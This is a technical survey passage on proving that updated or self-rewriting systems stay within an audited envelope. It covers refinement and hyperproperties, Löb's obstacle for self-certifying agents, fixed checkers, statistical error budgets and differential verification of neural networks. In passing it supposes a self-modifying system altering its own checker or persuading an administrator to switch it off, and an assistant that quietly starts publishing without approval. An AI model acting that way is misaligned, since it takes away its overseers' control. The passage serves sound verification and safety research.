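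This requirement has to refer to A's steps, because D has no steps of its own and would therefore pass a rule against stopping while one of its own steps is possible. With the requirement added, A has only two finished runs, ⟨read, ask, publish⟩ and ⟨read, draft⟩. D's only finished run is empty, so D now fails, while B still passes. A version that drafts every time and never publishes also passes, because A was free to draft. If the company needs publications, the audit has to state when the assistant must publish.

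### Versions that refuse inputs

A new version can also pass because its model leaves out inputs. Suppose A asks a person whether to publish, publishes after a yes and stops after a no, and the traces record the answer. Version F also asks, but its model has no step for receiving a no. Every trace of F's model is a trace of A, so F passes, but the certificate doesn't cover what F will do when somebody refuses.

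Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, describe this as a well-known defect of ordinary refinement, which lets a component succeed by constraining its environment. One remedy is to require every version to accept every input at any time. If the audit relied on more complicated assumptions about the inputs, the engineer then has to build these into the description of the component. Alur and colleagues instead model the environment separately and treat the comparison as a game between the component and its environment. For a system that exchanges inputs and outputs with a person, the idea comes down to two conditions on each pair of a new state s and an old state u:

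1. If the new version can produce an output in s, the old version can produce the same output in u, and the resulting states again form a pair.
2. If the old version can receive an input in u, the new version can receive the same input in s, and the resulting states again form a pair.

This is called alternating simulation because the direction of matching changes between outputs and inputs. F fails condition 2 because, after asking, it cannot receive a "no", whereas A can.

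Alur and colleagues prove that alternating simulation also preserves statements about what each side can bring about. If A has no way to force a publication whatever the person answers, no version that passes has one either. Ordinary containment doesn't guarantee this. For example, the only possible answer in F's model is yes, so F publishes every time it asks.

For finite systems, an algorithm can check alternating simulation in polynomial time. Checking the corresponding relation on traces is EXPTIME-complete, so it takes exponential time in the worst case. *Relating Alternating Relations for Conformance and Refinement* (Janssen, Vaandrager and Tretmans, 2019) compares this relation with several others that testers and verifiers developed independently for the same purpose. All of them coincide for deterministic systems, so an auditor who writes a deterministic envelope can use any of them.

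### The refinement paradox

Some requirements concern a system's whole set of traces, and no single trace can show whether the system meets them. Clarkson and Schneider call them hyperproperties. Formally, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the system's set of traces belongs to it.

Secrecy is the standard example. Suppose a program holds a secret bit and outputs one public bit, and the audit requires that the possible outputs do not depend on the secret. The old program may output 0, 1 or the secret. An engineer replaces it with a program that always outputs the secret.

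| Secret | Possible outputs, old program | Possible outputs, new program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

If each trace records the secret and the output, the old program has four traces and the new one has two of them. The new program is therefore contained in the old one, which a forward simulation proves. However, an observer who sees a 1 learns nothing about the secret from the old program but learns the secret from the new one, because the engineer removed the traces that made the other secret possible.

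This is the refinement paradox. Carroll Morgan explains that it arises because traditional refinement does not preserve ignorance. Researchers still study it. For example, *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (Kammüller, 2024) adds a treatment of it to a security framework for the proof assistant Isabelle.

A modified system can reveal confidential information even if it could have produced all the same outputs before the change, so the leak can be easy to miss. Suppose an assistant used to pick one of two open appointments at random to offer each visitor, and now offers the one that better suits its owner's confidential travel plans. Visitors can now infer something about those plans from the offer.

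### Which hyperproperties survive

A hyperproperty is subset-closed if, whenever a set of traces satisfies it, every subset does too. Such a hyperproperty therefore carries over to any new version whose traces are all traces of the old version. No other hyperproperty is guaranteed to carry over. If H is not subset-closed, some set T satisfies H while a subset T′ does not, so an old version with traces T and a new one with traces T′ form a counterexample. Clarkson and Schneider conclude that refinement preserves exactly the subset-closed hyperproperties.

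Whether secrecy carries over depends on how the auditor defines it. Generalized noninterference requires that for any two traces there is a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. In the example, the traces "secret 0, output 0" and "secret 1, output 1" require a trace "secret 0, output 1", which the new program lacks, so this property does not carry over. Observational determinism requires that runs which look alike to a public observer at the start continue to look alike. A violation is a pair of traces that look alike at the start and later differ. Removing traces cannot create such a pair, so observational determinism carries over. It is also much stricter, and the old program in the example already fails it, as does a language model that samples its words and shows them to the public.

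*Journey Beyond Full Abstraction (2018)* illustrates how to make any hyperproperty subset-closed by adding every subset of the sets it already contains. Doing this to the secrecy requirement would mean approving the leaking program. The other option is to require more of the new version, but keeping every hyperproperty means keeping every trace. *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation (2019)* proves that a compiler preserves all hyperproperties exactly when each compiled program has the same behaviours as its source. This is because "has exactly these traces" is itself a hyperproperty, which Version B violates because it never drafts.

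An auditor can avoid the paradox by examining the old version under every way of resolving its free choices. Attiya and Enea (2019), in *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context*, do this for data structures shared by several processes, where a scheduler decides which process moves next. They require that for each scheduler of the new version, some scheduler of the old version produces the same set of traces. They prove that this condition preserves hyperproperties and is equivalent to the existence of a forward simulation. The secret-bit example is consistent with this result because the old program also leaks under a scheduler that always picks the secret, so it would have failed such an audit. *On Strong Observational Refinement and Forward Simulation* (2021) later corrected the theorem by adding a progress condition, because an ordinary forward simulation is not enough when traces are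 infinite.

Some requirements on neural networks are also hyperproperties. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) formalises monotonicity (for example, a credit score may not fall as income rises) and dependency fairness (applicants who differ only in a sensitive attribute get the same classification). Both have the form "for all groups of inputs", so both are subset-closed and carry over to any system whose behaviour is contained in the old one's. But a deterministic network gives one output for each input, so a new network that accepts all inputs and is contained in the old one must be identical to it. Engineers therefore use a wider envelope, such as "within one point of the old score". Monotonicity is then guaranteed to carry over only if the envelope as a whole is monotone, which it usually isn't. If the old network gives 70.0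 at an income of 40,000 and 70.5 at 41,000, the new one may give 70.8 and 69.9, so the higher earner gets the lower score.

Such a requirement has to be proved again for the new network. Boetius and Leue feed a group of inputs to several copies of the network and add a small network that compares the results. This turns the hyperproperty into an ordinary property of one larger network, which existing tools can handle. Clarkson and Schneider prove that the same approach works whenever a violation involves at most k finite traces, for some fixed k, because checking a safety property of k copies running side by side is then enough.

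### How often things happen

Containment does not limit how often the new version does what the old one did rarely. Suppose the old version, A, only drafts in 99% of its runs, and in the other 1% it asks for approval and then publishes. The new version, B, asks for approval and publishes in every run. If one publication in a thousand contains a confidential detail that the approver overlooks, 10,000 requests lead to an average of 0.1 leaks with A and 10 with B, even though A could also produce every trace that B produces.

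Requirements on averages fail to carry over for the same reason. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a service contract that requires a mean response time of at most one second over all executions. An old version that usually answers in 0.2 seconds and very occasionally takes five can meet it. A new version that always takes five seconds does only what the old one could already do, but it breaks the contract. A limit on the response time in each trace would be a safety property and would carry over, but the old version would not have met a limit of one second.

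Lamport and Schneider note that hyperproperties about probability need a probability measure on the system's behaviours, which a set of traces alone does not provide. For these hyperproperties, the envelope has to limit probabilities.

### Many copies and a changing world

Some effects appear only when many copies act or many users compare their results. Suppose 100 copies of a purchasing assistant each order from one of ten suppliers at random, and the new version always orders from the first. The old version could have placed any of these orders, but the first supplier now receives 100 of them instead of about ten. Treating all 100 copies as one system and comparing its traces doesn't help, because the old copies could also have sent every order to the first supplier, with probability 10^−100, so that trace is in the envelope. A limit for the whole group, such as 20 orders per supplier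 per day, would help. The old copies did not guarantee this either, so something outside them has to enforce it.

Secrets can also leak across runs. Clarkson and Schneider consider a system that splits a secret into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. If the audit established that the old version's runs together never output all k shares, containment preserves this property because it is subset-closed. If the audit established only that no single run outputs all k shares, containment preserves only that weaker property, and users may be able to recover the secret from either version by pooling their answers.

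The consequences of an action can also change while the traces stay the same. Suppose *publish* placed a text on an internal website, and the company later opens the site to the public. B is still contained in A, so the certificate remains correct. But the audit is out of date, because the auditors accepted ⟨read, ask, publish⟩ when only colleagues could read the result. If they re-examine the envelope and still accept all of it, every certificate issued against it remains usable. If they reject some of its traces, the certificate no longer shows that B is acceptable.

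### Long series of updates

Exact containment holds across any number of updates. If each version is contained in the one before it, the last is contained in the first. Haesaert, Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2016) prove the corresponding result for exact simulations between probabilistic systems in *Verification of General Markov Decision Processes by Approximate Similarity Relations*. However, if each version is compared only with its predecessor, no later version can restore behaviour that an update removed and still pass. For example, if A drafts and its successor B does not, a version after B that drafts again fails the comparison with B, even though it is contained in A.

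Exact matching is too strict for systems that produce physical quantities such as speeds or temperatures. *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) therefore defines approximate simulation, which works like forward simulation except that the outputs of paired states may differ by up to a tolerance ε. If the old version's outputs always stay further than ε from every unsafe value, the new version is safe.

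At a fixed tolerance, approximate simulation does not carry over along a chain. Let version 1 match version 2 within ε₂, and let the original match version 1 within ε₁. Whenever version 2 takes a step, version 1 has a matching step, and the original has a step that matches version 1's. If the three outputs at that point are x₂, x₁ and x₀, the triangle inequality gives

|x₂ − x₀| ≤ |x₂ − x₁| + |x₁ − x₀| ≤ ε₂ + ε₁.

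So the original matches version 2 within ε₁ + ε₂, and in general the errors of all the updates add up.

Suppose an audited robot arm never moves faster than 1.5 metres per second, and speeds of 2.0 or more are unsafe. The company accepts an update if the arm's speed always stays within 0.03 metres per second of the previous version's. After 16 updates, the arm can move at 1.98 metres per second at most, so it is still guaranteed to be safe. After 17, it can reach an unsafe 2.01 even though every update passed.

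Measuring each version against the original prevents this. If all twenty changes raised the speed by the full 0.03, the direct comparison gives a distance of 0.60 and version 20 fails. If the changes mostly cancelled out, the distance may be only 0.04, and version 20 passes even though the sum of the errors would have ruled it out. However, the proof becomes harder as the versions grow apart, because the methods for finding a simulation rely on the two programs being similar. A company could therefore keep a running total of the errors, compare directly with the original when the total approaches 0.5, and then reset the total to the distance it finds.

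For discrete systems, *Simulation Distances (2010)* defines a robustness distance, which measures how far a system can deviate from the description of an implementation without violating its specification. This corresponds to the 0.5 in the robot example. The distance between two systems doesn't grow when each runs in parallel with the same third system, so an engineer can measure a changed component on its own. *Interface Simulation Distances (2012)* proves the triangle inequality for distances based on alternating simulation, so a chain of small errors has the same kind of bound when the comparison also covers which inputs the systems accept.

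In random systems, the probabilities of error accumulate as well. Haesaert and colleagues allow the match between two systems to fail at each step with probability at most δ, and prove that both ε and δ add along a chain. They compared a simple noise-free model of heating in a two-zone office building with a noisy one, using a temperature tolerance of ε = 0.16 and δ = 0.073. The bound was cautious in a 200-step simulation, where the error exceeded the tolerance 4 times and the theory allowed for about 15.

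The effect of δ also grows with the length of a run. Over n points in time, the probability that the match fails at least once is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n. For δ = 0.001 and n = 100, this is 9.5%. After twenty updates, each with δ = 0.001, the chain guarantees only δ = 0.02, and the upper bound for the same n rises to 87%. A direct comparison of the twentieth version with the original may give a much smaller δ.

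## When a system certifies its own successors

In the cases so far, engineers changed a system and somebody else checked the certificate. A system that rewrites its own code may have to check the certificate itself, and a rewrite can then change the code that does the checking. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, analysed this case years before anybody could build such a system.

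### The Gödel machine

The best-known design comes from Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine is a program with two parts. One acts in the world, for example by steering a robot, and the other searches for proofs. The proof searcher starts from axioms, which are statements it may take for granted. They describe the hardware, the program's initial code, the designer's knowledge of the environment, and a utility function, which scores expected future rewards and takes account of the cost of computing. The machine rewrites itself in three steps:

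1. The searcher generates a candidate rewrite together with an attempted proof.
2. A check tests whether the proof shows that making this rewrite now has higher utility than leaving the program as it is.
3. If so, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

The search continues if the program is left as it is, so the utility of leaving it unchanged already reflects any better rewrite the search might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite that passes is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial search method. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts the design and supplies the axioms and the utility function from outside as read-only data.

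A Gödel machine has to ignore improvements that it cannot prove useful. Schmidhuber accepts this limit, arguing that humans can't do much either when no proof exists. But engineers regularly adopt changes based on good test results.

The same mechanism could enforce containment if the machine had to prove that its successor stays within the audited envelope, instead of proving higher utility.

### Löb's theorem and the obstacle

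Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, asked whether a self-modifying system could approve a successor built like itself. They called these systems tiling agents because the design repeats from one version to the next. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, analysed a simple case. An agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests something better and supplies a proof. The agent follows the suggestion only if the proof is valid. Anyone who trusts the logic can see that this agent does at least as well as the default, but the agent cannot use that argument to approve a successor of the same design.

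For containment, the difficulty arises as follows. Let T be a consistent theory that covers basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Write □P for "T proves P". Let Cont(k) mean that version k and all the versions installed after it stay inside the envelope. Version 0 is considering version 1, which will install any candidate k that arrives with a T-proof of Cont(k). Version 0 doesn't know which candidates will arrive, so to prove Cont(1) it needs T to prove, for every k,

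□Cont(k) → Cont(k).

A weaker statement would not be enough if anyone can submit candidates. If T proved Cont(k) for some k that breaks the rules, version 1 could install k and leave the envelope.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, says that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P itself. It follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency:

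1. Suppose T proves □P → P.
2. Let T′ be T with "not P" as an extra axiom. T′ proves that P is false, so by step 1 it also proves that □P is false.
3. T fails to prove P exactly when T′ is consistent, because deriving a contradiction from "not P" amounts to proving P. So T′ proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ is inconsistent. T therefore proves P.

If T proved □Cont(k) → Cont(k) for every k, it would then prove Cont(k) for every k, including the office assistant that publishes without asking. But a proof in T that follows the assistant's two steps shows that it leaves the envelope, so T would be inconsistent, contrary to assumption. Version 0 must therefore refuse version 1, even if version 1 is an exact copy of version 0.

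This problem comes from having to trust proofs that don't exist yet. According to *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a system seemingly cannot trust its future versions to prove their actions safe without predicting which actions they will take. A finished proof about a single successor that will not replace itself avoids the problem, because T has already proved the statement and nobody needs the general principle that whatever T proves is true.

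The obstacle also limits only what the system can prove, so an auditor who believes that T is consistent can accept the whole chain. If Cont(k) were false, some finite run would leave the envelope, and T could prove that it does. A consistent T therefore never proves a false Cont(k). *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* makes a similar argument: anyone who relies on a logic must already believe, outside that logic, that its conclusions are true, and this belief extends to proofs from other sources. This is a good answer for a human auditor, but it doesn't help a system whose own rule requires a proof in T. Adding the belief to the system's axioms creates a stronger theory, which cannot prove its own consistency either.

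### A fixed checker

The obstacle disappears if every version must check its candidate successors with the same suitable checker. This argument is derived from standard theorems, not taken from a paper.

Let V be a program that receives a candidate k and a certificate c, always halts, and answers "accept" or "reject". Let B(k) mean that while k is in control, it adds no step that takes the trace out of the envelope, does not alter V, and installs only candidates that V has accepted. Suppose that

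1. T proves that for all k and c, if V accepts k with c, then B(k) holds; and
2. T proves B(0), on the basis of the audit.

Then T proves that the chain never leaves the envelope, however long it gets. The proof is by induction. B(0) holds by assumption 2. If B(n) holds, version n installs only a successor that V has accepted, so B(n+1) holds by assumption 1. No version in the chain adds a first forbidden step, so no trace leaves the envelope.

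This proof does not rely on the principle that whatever T proves is true. It does rely on assumption 1, which T can prove for some checkers but, by Löb's theorem, not for its own proof checker. That checker is fixed and always halts, so those two properties are not enough. If V checks finite simulation relations, T can prove assumption 1 by showing, by induction on the length of runs, that simulation implies trace containment. V must also check that the state in which the candidate takes over fits the trace so far.

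V can accept proofs if they come from a theory weaker than T. For example, ZFC proves that everything provable in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, is true. A checker that accepts only Peano-arithmetic proofs of B(k) therefore satisfies assumption 1 with ZFC as T, and the chain can go on forever.

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, builds a system along these lines, though without discussing Löb's theorem. A proposer (a person or a language model) submits a change with a proof, and a small trusted gate checks it. In Amin's example, programs can modify the interpreter that runs them, and the gate requires a proof in Lean that the change only adds to what the interpreter could do before. One change gives a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24. It passes, and (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. A change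 that would double every numerical result fails. Programs can also change the gate's own policy, but only through another gate one level up, so anyone who wants a guarantee for the whole system has to trust the higher gate.

### What the fixed checker costs

A fixed checker rejects some good successors. If V accepts only forward simulations, it rejects version E of the office assistant, even though E has exactly the same traces as A. When a system has infinitely many states, V can't check the pairs of a simulation relation one by one, so it needs a proof that covers them all, in a theory that T can prove sound. V must therefore also reject any candidate whose containment can be proved only from stronger axioms.

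The system also can't replace V with a better checker. People outside the system can, if they first complete a proof that the new checker is sound, and they need a new proof for each replacement. If the system may make these replacements itself whenever it has a T-proof that the new checker is sound, the obstacle returns.

B(k) includes the condition that the system does not interfere with V, which is hard to establish for a system that acts in the world. The proof may cover every instruction the system can execute and still omit the possibility that the system persuades an administrator to switch V off.

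### Other ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's simplest remedy, as Fallenstein and Soares explain it, uses a sequence of theories. T₀ is ZFC, and each later theory adds the axiom that everything the previous theory proves is true. A system that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆. After seven rewrites the system uses T₀ and cannot approve another successor by this argument.

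A newer construction avoids the countdown. It provides an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, and each theory proves that the next can be trusted. This trust covers only statements of the form "for every number of steps n, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each n separately. Fallenstein and Soares give the example that the AI has not destroyed the world up to time n. Containment has the same form whenever a computer can check all runs of n steps, so the construction suits it well. Unlike a fixed checker, the construction lets each version accept any proof in its own theory.

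Some remedies give the system too much trust in itself. Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button but doesn't mind when. It reasons that waiting is fine because its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* reports that a proposal called Marcello's Waterfall has this problem, while a modification called the Consistency Waterfall does not. The paradox threatens liveness properties but not containment, because a chain of versions that only postpones action stays inside the envelope, as version D of the office assistant does.

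Other researchers replaced proofs with probabilities. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities, but Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox affects it in almost the same form. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. It studies agents that choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they are in. Under five assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

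The assumptions are strong. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also be able to estimate how good its future choice will be before it knows what it will choose, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience* relaxes this second assumption by allowing an error in the estimate, and shows that the error carries over to the result without growing. Demski and colleagues call their results sketches, and even finished versions would provide little evidence that behaviour stays within the envelope, because an agent with no wish to change may already be outside it.

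All this work assumes agents that reason in ways no deployed AI system does. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is an unrealistic tool for reasoning about the physical world, but defend it as a natural tool for reasoning about the source code of future versions. They also expect similar problems of self-reference in other frameworks. Their defence is stronger for ordinary code than for neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers. Amin argues that language models that write proofs along with their proposals have made proof requirements more practical. The machine-written proofs about large software libraries support this, but they are also about ordinary code.

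### Replacing proof with measurement

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the self-rewriting and drops the proof. It changes its own code and uses test results to guide the search for better versions. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, also rely on tests but add a guarantee: the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement stays below a chosen limit. Improvement here means a higher average score on a fixed measure. Each attempt goes through four steps:

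1. Choose a candidate, using any information available.
2. Freeze the candidate, the current version and the scoring rule.
3. Reserve part of the total error budget for this attempt.
4. Compare the two versions on freshly sampled examples, and install the candidate only if the evidence is strong enough for the reserved error level. Otherwise keep the current version.

No rewrite must be able to change the program that runs these steps, the test data or the record of the budget. Wu and colleagues' method therefore needs a fixed gate, as the proof-based approach does, but its gate accepts a different kind of evidence.

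### Dividing an error budget over many changes

Suppose a system tests each candidate at an error level of 5%, so a worthless candidate has at most a 5% chance of passing. If the system tests 40 worthless candidates, and each independently has exactly a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

To keep the total at δ = 5%, the system can give attempt number k the level

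αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)).

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first n levels add up to δ(1 − 1/(n + 1)), which is below δ. The probability of at least one wrong acceptance is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual attempts, so it also stays below δ. This holds even though earlier results influence which candidates the system tries later, provided each test is valid given everything before it.

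| Attempt | Error level when δ = 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.83% |
| 10 | 0.045% |
| 100 | 0.0005% |

Failed attempts also use up the budget, and a restart must not reset the count to one. If the number of attempts has a known maximum K, the system can give each attempt δ/K.

Later candidates need more evidence, but the requirement grows slowly. Wu and colleagues derive a formula for how many paired comparisons are enough. For a 90% chance of accepting a real gain of two percentage points, it gives 59,000 at the first attempt and 126,000 at the hundredth. If there is a maximum strength of evidence that any single attempt can provide, the expected number of acceptances is finite, so the system eventually stops changing.

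Wu and colleagues tried the method on a numerical integration program that adjusted its own settings, running 2,000 series of 40 rounds each. When the program adopted every change that looked good in a quick test, 76.5% of the series included at least one change that was not an improvement. With the error budget, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took about nine times as many comparisons. Testing every change at the 5% level, without a shared budget, also produced no errors. It took fewer comparisons than the error budget and ended with a slightly higher success rate.

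In simulations with artificial scores, the shared budget reduced the proportion of series with errors to 0.15–0.20%, from 3.35–3.95% when every change faced its own 5% test. But nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect, and the stricter tests also rejected useful changes, so the final scores were lower. These experiments give little reason to prefer a shared budget when a wrong acceptance does little harm, though it makes more sense when a single one would be serious.

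Wu and colleagues also ran the method on an image classifier. The first candidate gained 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 sampled comparisons, and the system installed it. The second had gained 0.4 points on the development data but showed no gain on the fresh comparisons, where 401 images were classified correctly only by the new version and 405 only by the old one, so the system kept the old version. Two attempts show that the procedure can run but are far too few to measure how often it errs.

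Accepting a new version only if it is a real improvement prevents the measured score from declining over a series of updates, which can happen if each version only has to be not much worse than the last. Wu and colleagues credit Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) with analysing this problem, known as "bio-creep", in medical prediction software. Small approximation errors add up over a chain of versions in a similar way.

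The certified quantity is still an average, and Wu and colleagues note that it does not bound catastrophic losses. An office assistant could raise its average score by writing better drafts, but also start publishing without approval once in 100,000 runs. It would pass the test even though it had left the envelope. The score could instead be the share of runs that break a rule, but sampling can only show that this share is small, not that it is zero.

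Wu and colleagues describe two systems from 2026 that pursue the same aim. Sengupta's SEA builds an error budget into a larger agent architecture. Safe Harness, by Cai and colleagues, gives guarantees for finite runs and distinguishes between a system that stops improving because it no longer finds good changes and one that finds them but cannot certify them. A self-modifying agent can also change the situations it encounters so that earlier tests no longer represent them. Sengupta does not prove that SEA's combined system is safe under such shifts.

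## Comparing an old and a new neural network on every input

Sampled tests cannot rule out rare violations, but for small neural networks a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. An engineer picks a region of inputs, such as all sensor readings within their normal ranges, and checks whether the outputs of the old and new networks differ by at most a set amount ε for every input in that region. For a classifier, the engineer can instead check whether both networks always give the highest score to the same class. Teuber, Kern and colleagues call these requirements ε equivalence and Top-1 equivalence in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024).

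### Why separate analysis is wasteful

Most of this research concerns networks built from layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and usually applies ReLU, the function max(0, x), which turns negative numbers into zero.

Interval propagation sends ranges through such a network instead of single numbers:

1. Give each input a range, such as 0 to 10.
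2. For each neuron, work out the smallest and largest possible sum. The smallest sum uses the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. The largest sum uses the opposite ends.
3. Apply ReLU to both ends of the range.
4. Repeat this layer by layer up to the output.

The final range contains every output the network can produce on the region, so the method is sound. But it is often far too wide, because it ignores the links between values. If x lies between 0 and 10, interval propagation places x − x between −10 and 10. (The weights can be ranges too, which allows an engineer to certify a range of weight changes in advance.)

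The same weakness makes interval propagation overestimate how much two networks can differ. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 10, the old network outputs 2.0·max(0, x), and an update changes this to 1.9·max(0, x). Interval propagation puts the old output between 0 and 20 and the new one between 0 and 19. From these ranges alone, the old output minus the new one could be anything from 0 − 19 = −19 to 20 − 0 = 20. A difference of −19 would require the old network to receive x = 0 and the new one x = 10, but both receive the same input. The real difference is 0.1·max(0, x), which lies between 0 and 1.

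Splitting the region into smaller pieces helps, but slowly. To prove that the difference never exceeds 1.5, separate analysis needs 38 pieces in this example. For a network with five inputs, splitting each input as finely would produce 38⁵ pieces, or about 79 million.

### Tracking the difference

Differential verification avoids this waste by computing a range for the difference at every neuron, alongside the ranges for the two networks. Let h be a value in the old network, h′ the matching value in the new one, and d = h − h′. If the next layer multiplies them by the weights w and w′, the new difference is

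wh − w′h′ = (w − w′)h + w′d.

The first term is the difference that comes from this layer's weights, and the second is the difference that comes from earlier layers. If the biases differ, their difference is a third term. In the example, both networks compute the same max(0, x), so d = 0 and h lies between 0 and 10. The output difference is then (2.0 − 1.9)·h + 1.9·0, which lies between 0 and 1. When an update changes the weights only a little, w − w′ is small and the bound stays tight.

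ReLU needs separate treatment, because its effect on the difference depends on the signs of the two neurons' sums:

- If both sums are positive, ReLU changes neither, so the difference stays the same.
- If both are negative, both neurons output zero, so the difference is zero.
- If only the old neuron's sum is positive, the difference equals that sum. If only the new neuron's sum is positive, the difference equals minus that sum.
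- If the ranges leave a sign open, the tool has to approximate. It can use the fact that the difference after ReLU always lies between zero and the difference before it. A difference between 0.1 and 0.3, for example, becomes one between 0 and 0.3.

Researchers call a neuron unstable if its sum could have either sign. Unstable neurons are the main source of imprecision.

Paulsen and colleagues introduced differential verification in 2020 with ReluDiff, which falls back on plain ranges at unstable neurons. Their second tool that year, NeuroDiff, is more precise because it bounds the difference at those neurons with linear functions, according to Li, Song and Li (2026) in *SimCert*.

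VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, uses zonotopes. A zonotope represents each value as a centre plus a weighted sum of shared variables that each lie between −1 and 1, so two values that depend on the same input stay linked. VeryDiff passes three zonotopes through the layers together, one each for the old network, the new network and the difference between them. If the final bound on the difference is too wide, VeryDiff cuts the input region in half and repeats the analysis on each half.

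Teuber and colleagues compared original networks with pruned versions, which had neurons or connections removed and were in some cases retrained. One set of networks, ACAS Xu, advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions, and the other, trained on MNIST images, recognises handwritten digits. α,β-CROWN is a leading general-purpose verifier that does not track differences between networks. NeuroDiff checks a slightly different property, so it needed a separate comparison.

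| Networks | Other tool | Certified by VeryDiff | Certified by the other tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 150 | 121 |
| MNIST | α,β-CROWN | 352 | 175 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuroDiff | 169 | 121 |
| MNIST | NeuroDiff | 457 | 410 |

VeryDiff certified about fifteen times as many MNIST cases with difference tracking as with it switched off. α,β-CROWN found 110 real violations on MNIST, while VeryDiff found 62, so an engineer whose update fails to get a certificate has good reason to run both tools.

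### Closeness and the audit's margin

A new network can be provably close to the old one and still leave the audited envelope. Suppose the audit in the example above allowed outputs up to 20.5. The old network never exceeds 20, so it has a margin of 0.5. An update to 2.1·max(0, x) differs from the old network by at most 1, but its output reaches 21, which is over the limit.

As with the robot arm's speed limit, the new network is safe if ε is no larger than the smallest margin that the old network had anywhere in the region. An auditor who wants to make later updates easier to certify should therefore record this margin. If the audit report records only a pass, the engineer has to assume that the margin is zero. The margin is also zero if the envelope is the old network's own set of traces.

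Suppose the old classifier scores "stop" at 3.00 and "go" at 2.90, and the new one scores them at 2.95 and 2.96. No score has moved by more than 0.06, but the decision has changed from "stop" to "go".

### Why tracking does not help with the top class

Teuber and colleagues found that tracking the difference between the two networks made proofs of Top-1 equivalence slower. Their explanation applies to any method of bounding that difference.

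A network's lead is its score for the old network's top class minus its score for a rival class. Suppose tracking proves that the update reduces the lead by at most 0.3. Top-1 equivalence requires the new lead to be at least 0 whenever the old lead is. But when the old lead is 0, the bound guarantees only that the new lead is at least −0.3, so the rival could win. The bound is enough on its own only if the update cannot reduce the lead at all, which is true of few real updates.

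Their solution is to require agreement only where the old network is confident. A classifier's confidence is the probability that softmax assigns to its top class. If this is at least c, every other class has a probability of at most 1 − c, so the top class is at least c/(1 − c) times as probable as any rival. Under softmax, the ratio of two probabilities is e raised to the difference between the scores. The old lead is therefore at least

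ln(c / (1 − c)).

A confidence threshold of c = 90% guarantees a lead of about 2.2, and c = 99% guarantees about 4.6. If the update reduces no lead by more than 0.3, the two networks agree wherever the old one is at least 57.5% confident. The guaranteed lead has the same role here as the margin in the audit.

Teuber and colleagues tested this on small networks that classify jets of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where strict time limits make pruning attractive. VeryDiff certified 77 queries and α,β-CROWN certified 18. On the queries that both solved, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times faster. The regions covered a set number of standard deviations in every input, making them much larger than the small neighbourhoods of individual data points covered by most earlier work on equivalence.

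Some of the certificates were very weak. α,β-CROWN obtained guarantees for only ten of the networks, and for three of those neither tool could prove agreement at a confidence threshold below 99.99999%. If the old network doesn't reach the threshold anywhere in the region, the certificate covers nothing. To be useful, a certificate must therefore come with a count of the realistic inputs that reach the threshold. The certificate leaves out inputs on which the old network was unsure, and an auditor may care about these most.

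### When the two versions receive different inputs

All these proofs give both networks the same input. In a control system this holds only for the first step. If the new network steers slightly further to the left, the next camera image differs from the one the old network would have received. Let x be the old network's input and x′ the new one's. Then

|old(x) − new(x′)| ≤ |old(x) − old(x′)| + |old(x′) − new(x′)|.

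Differential verification bounds the last term. The middle term is how much one network's output can change when its input changes slightly, anywhere in the region. Researchers call a limit on this change global robustness.

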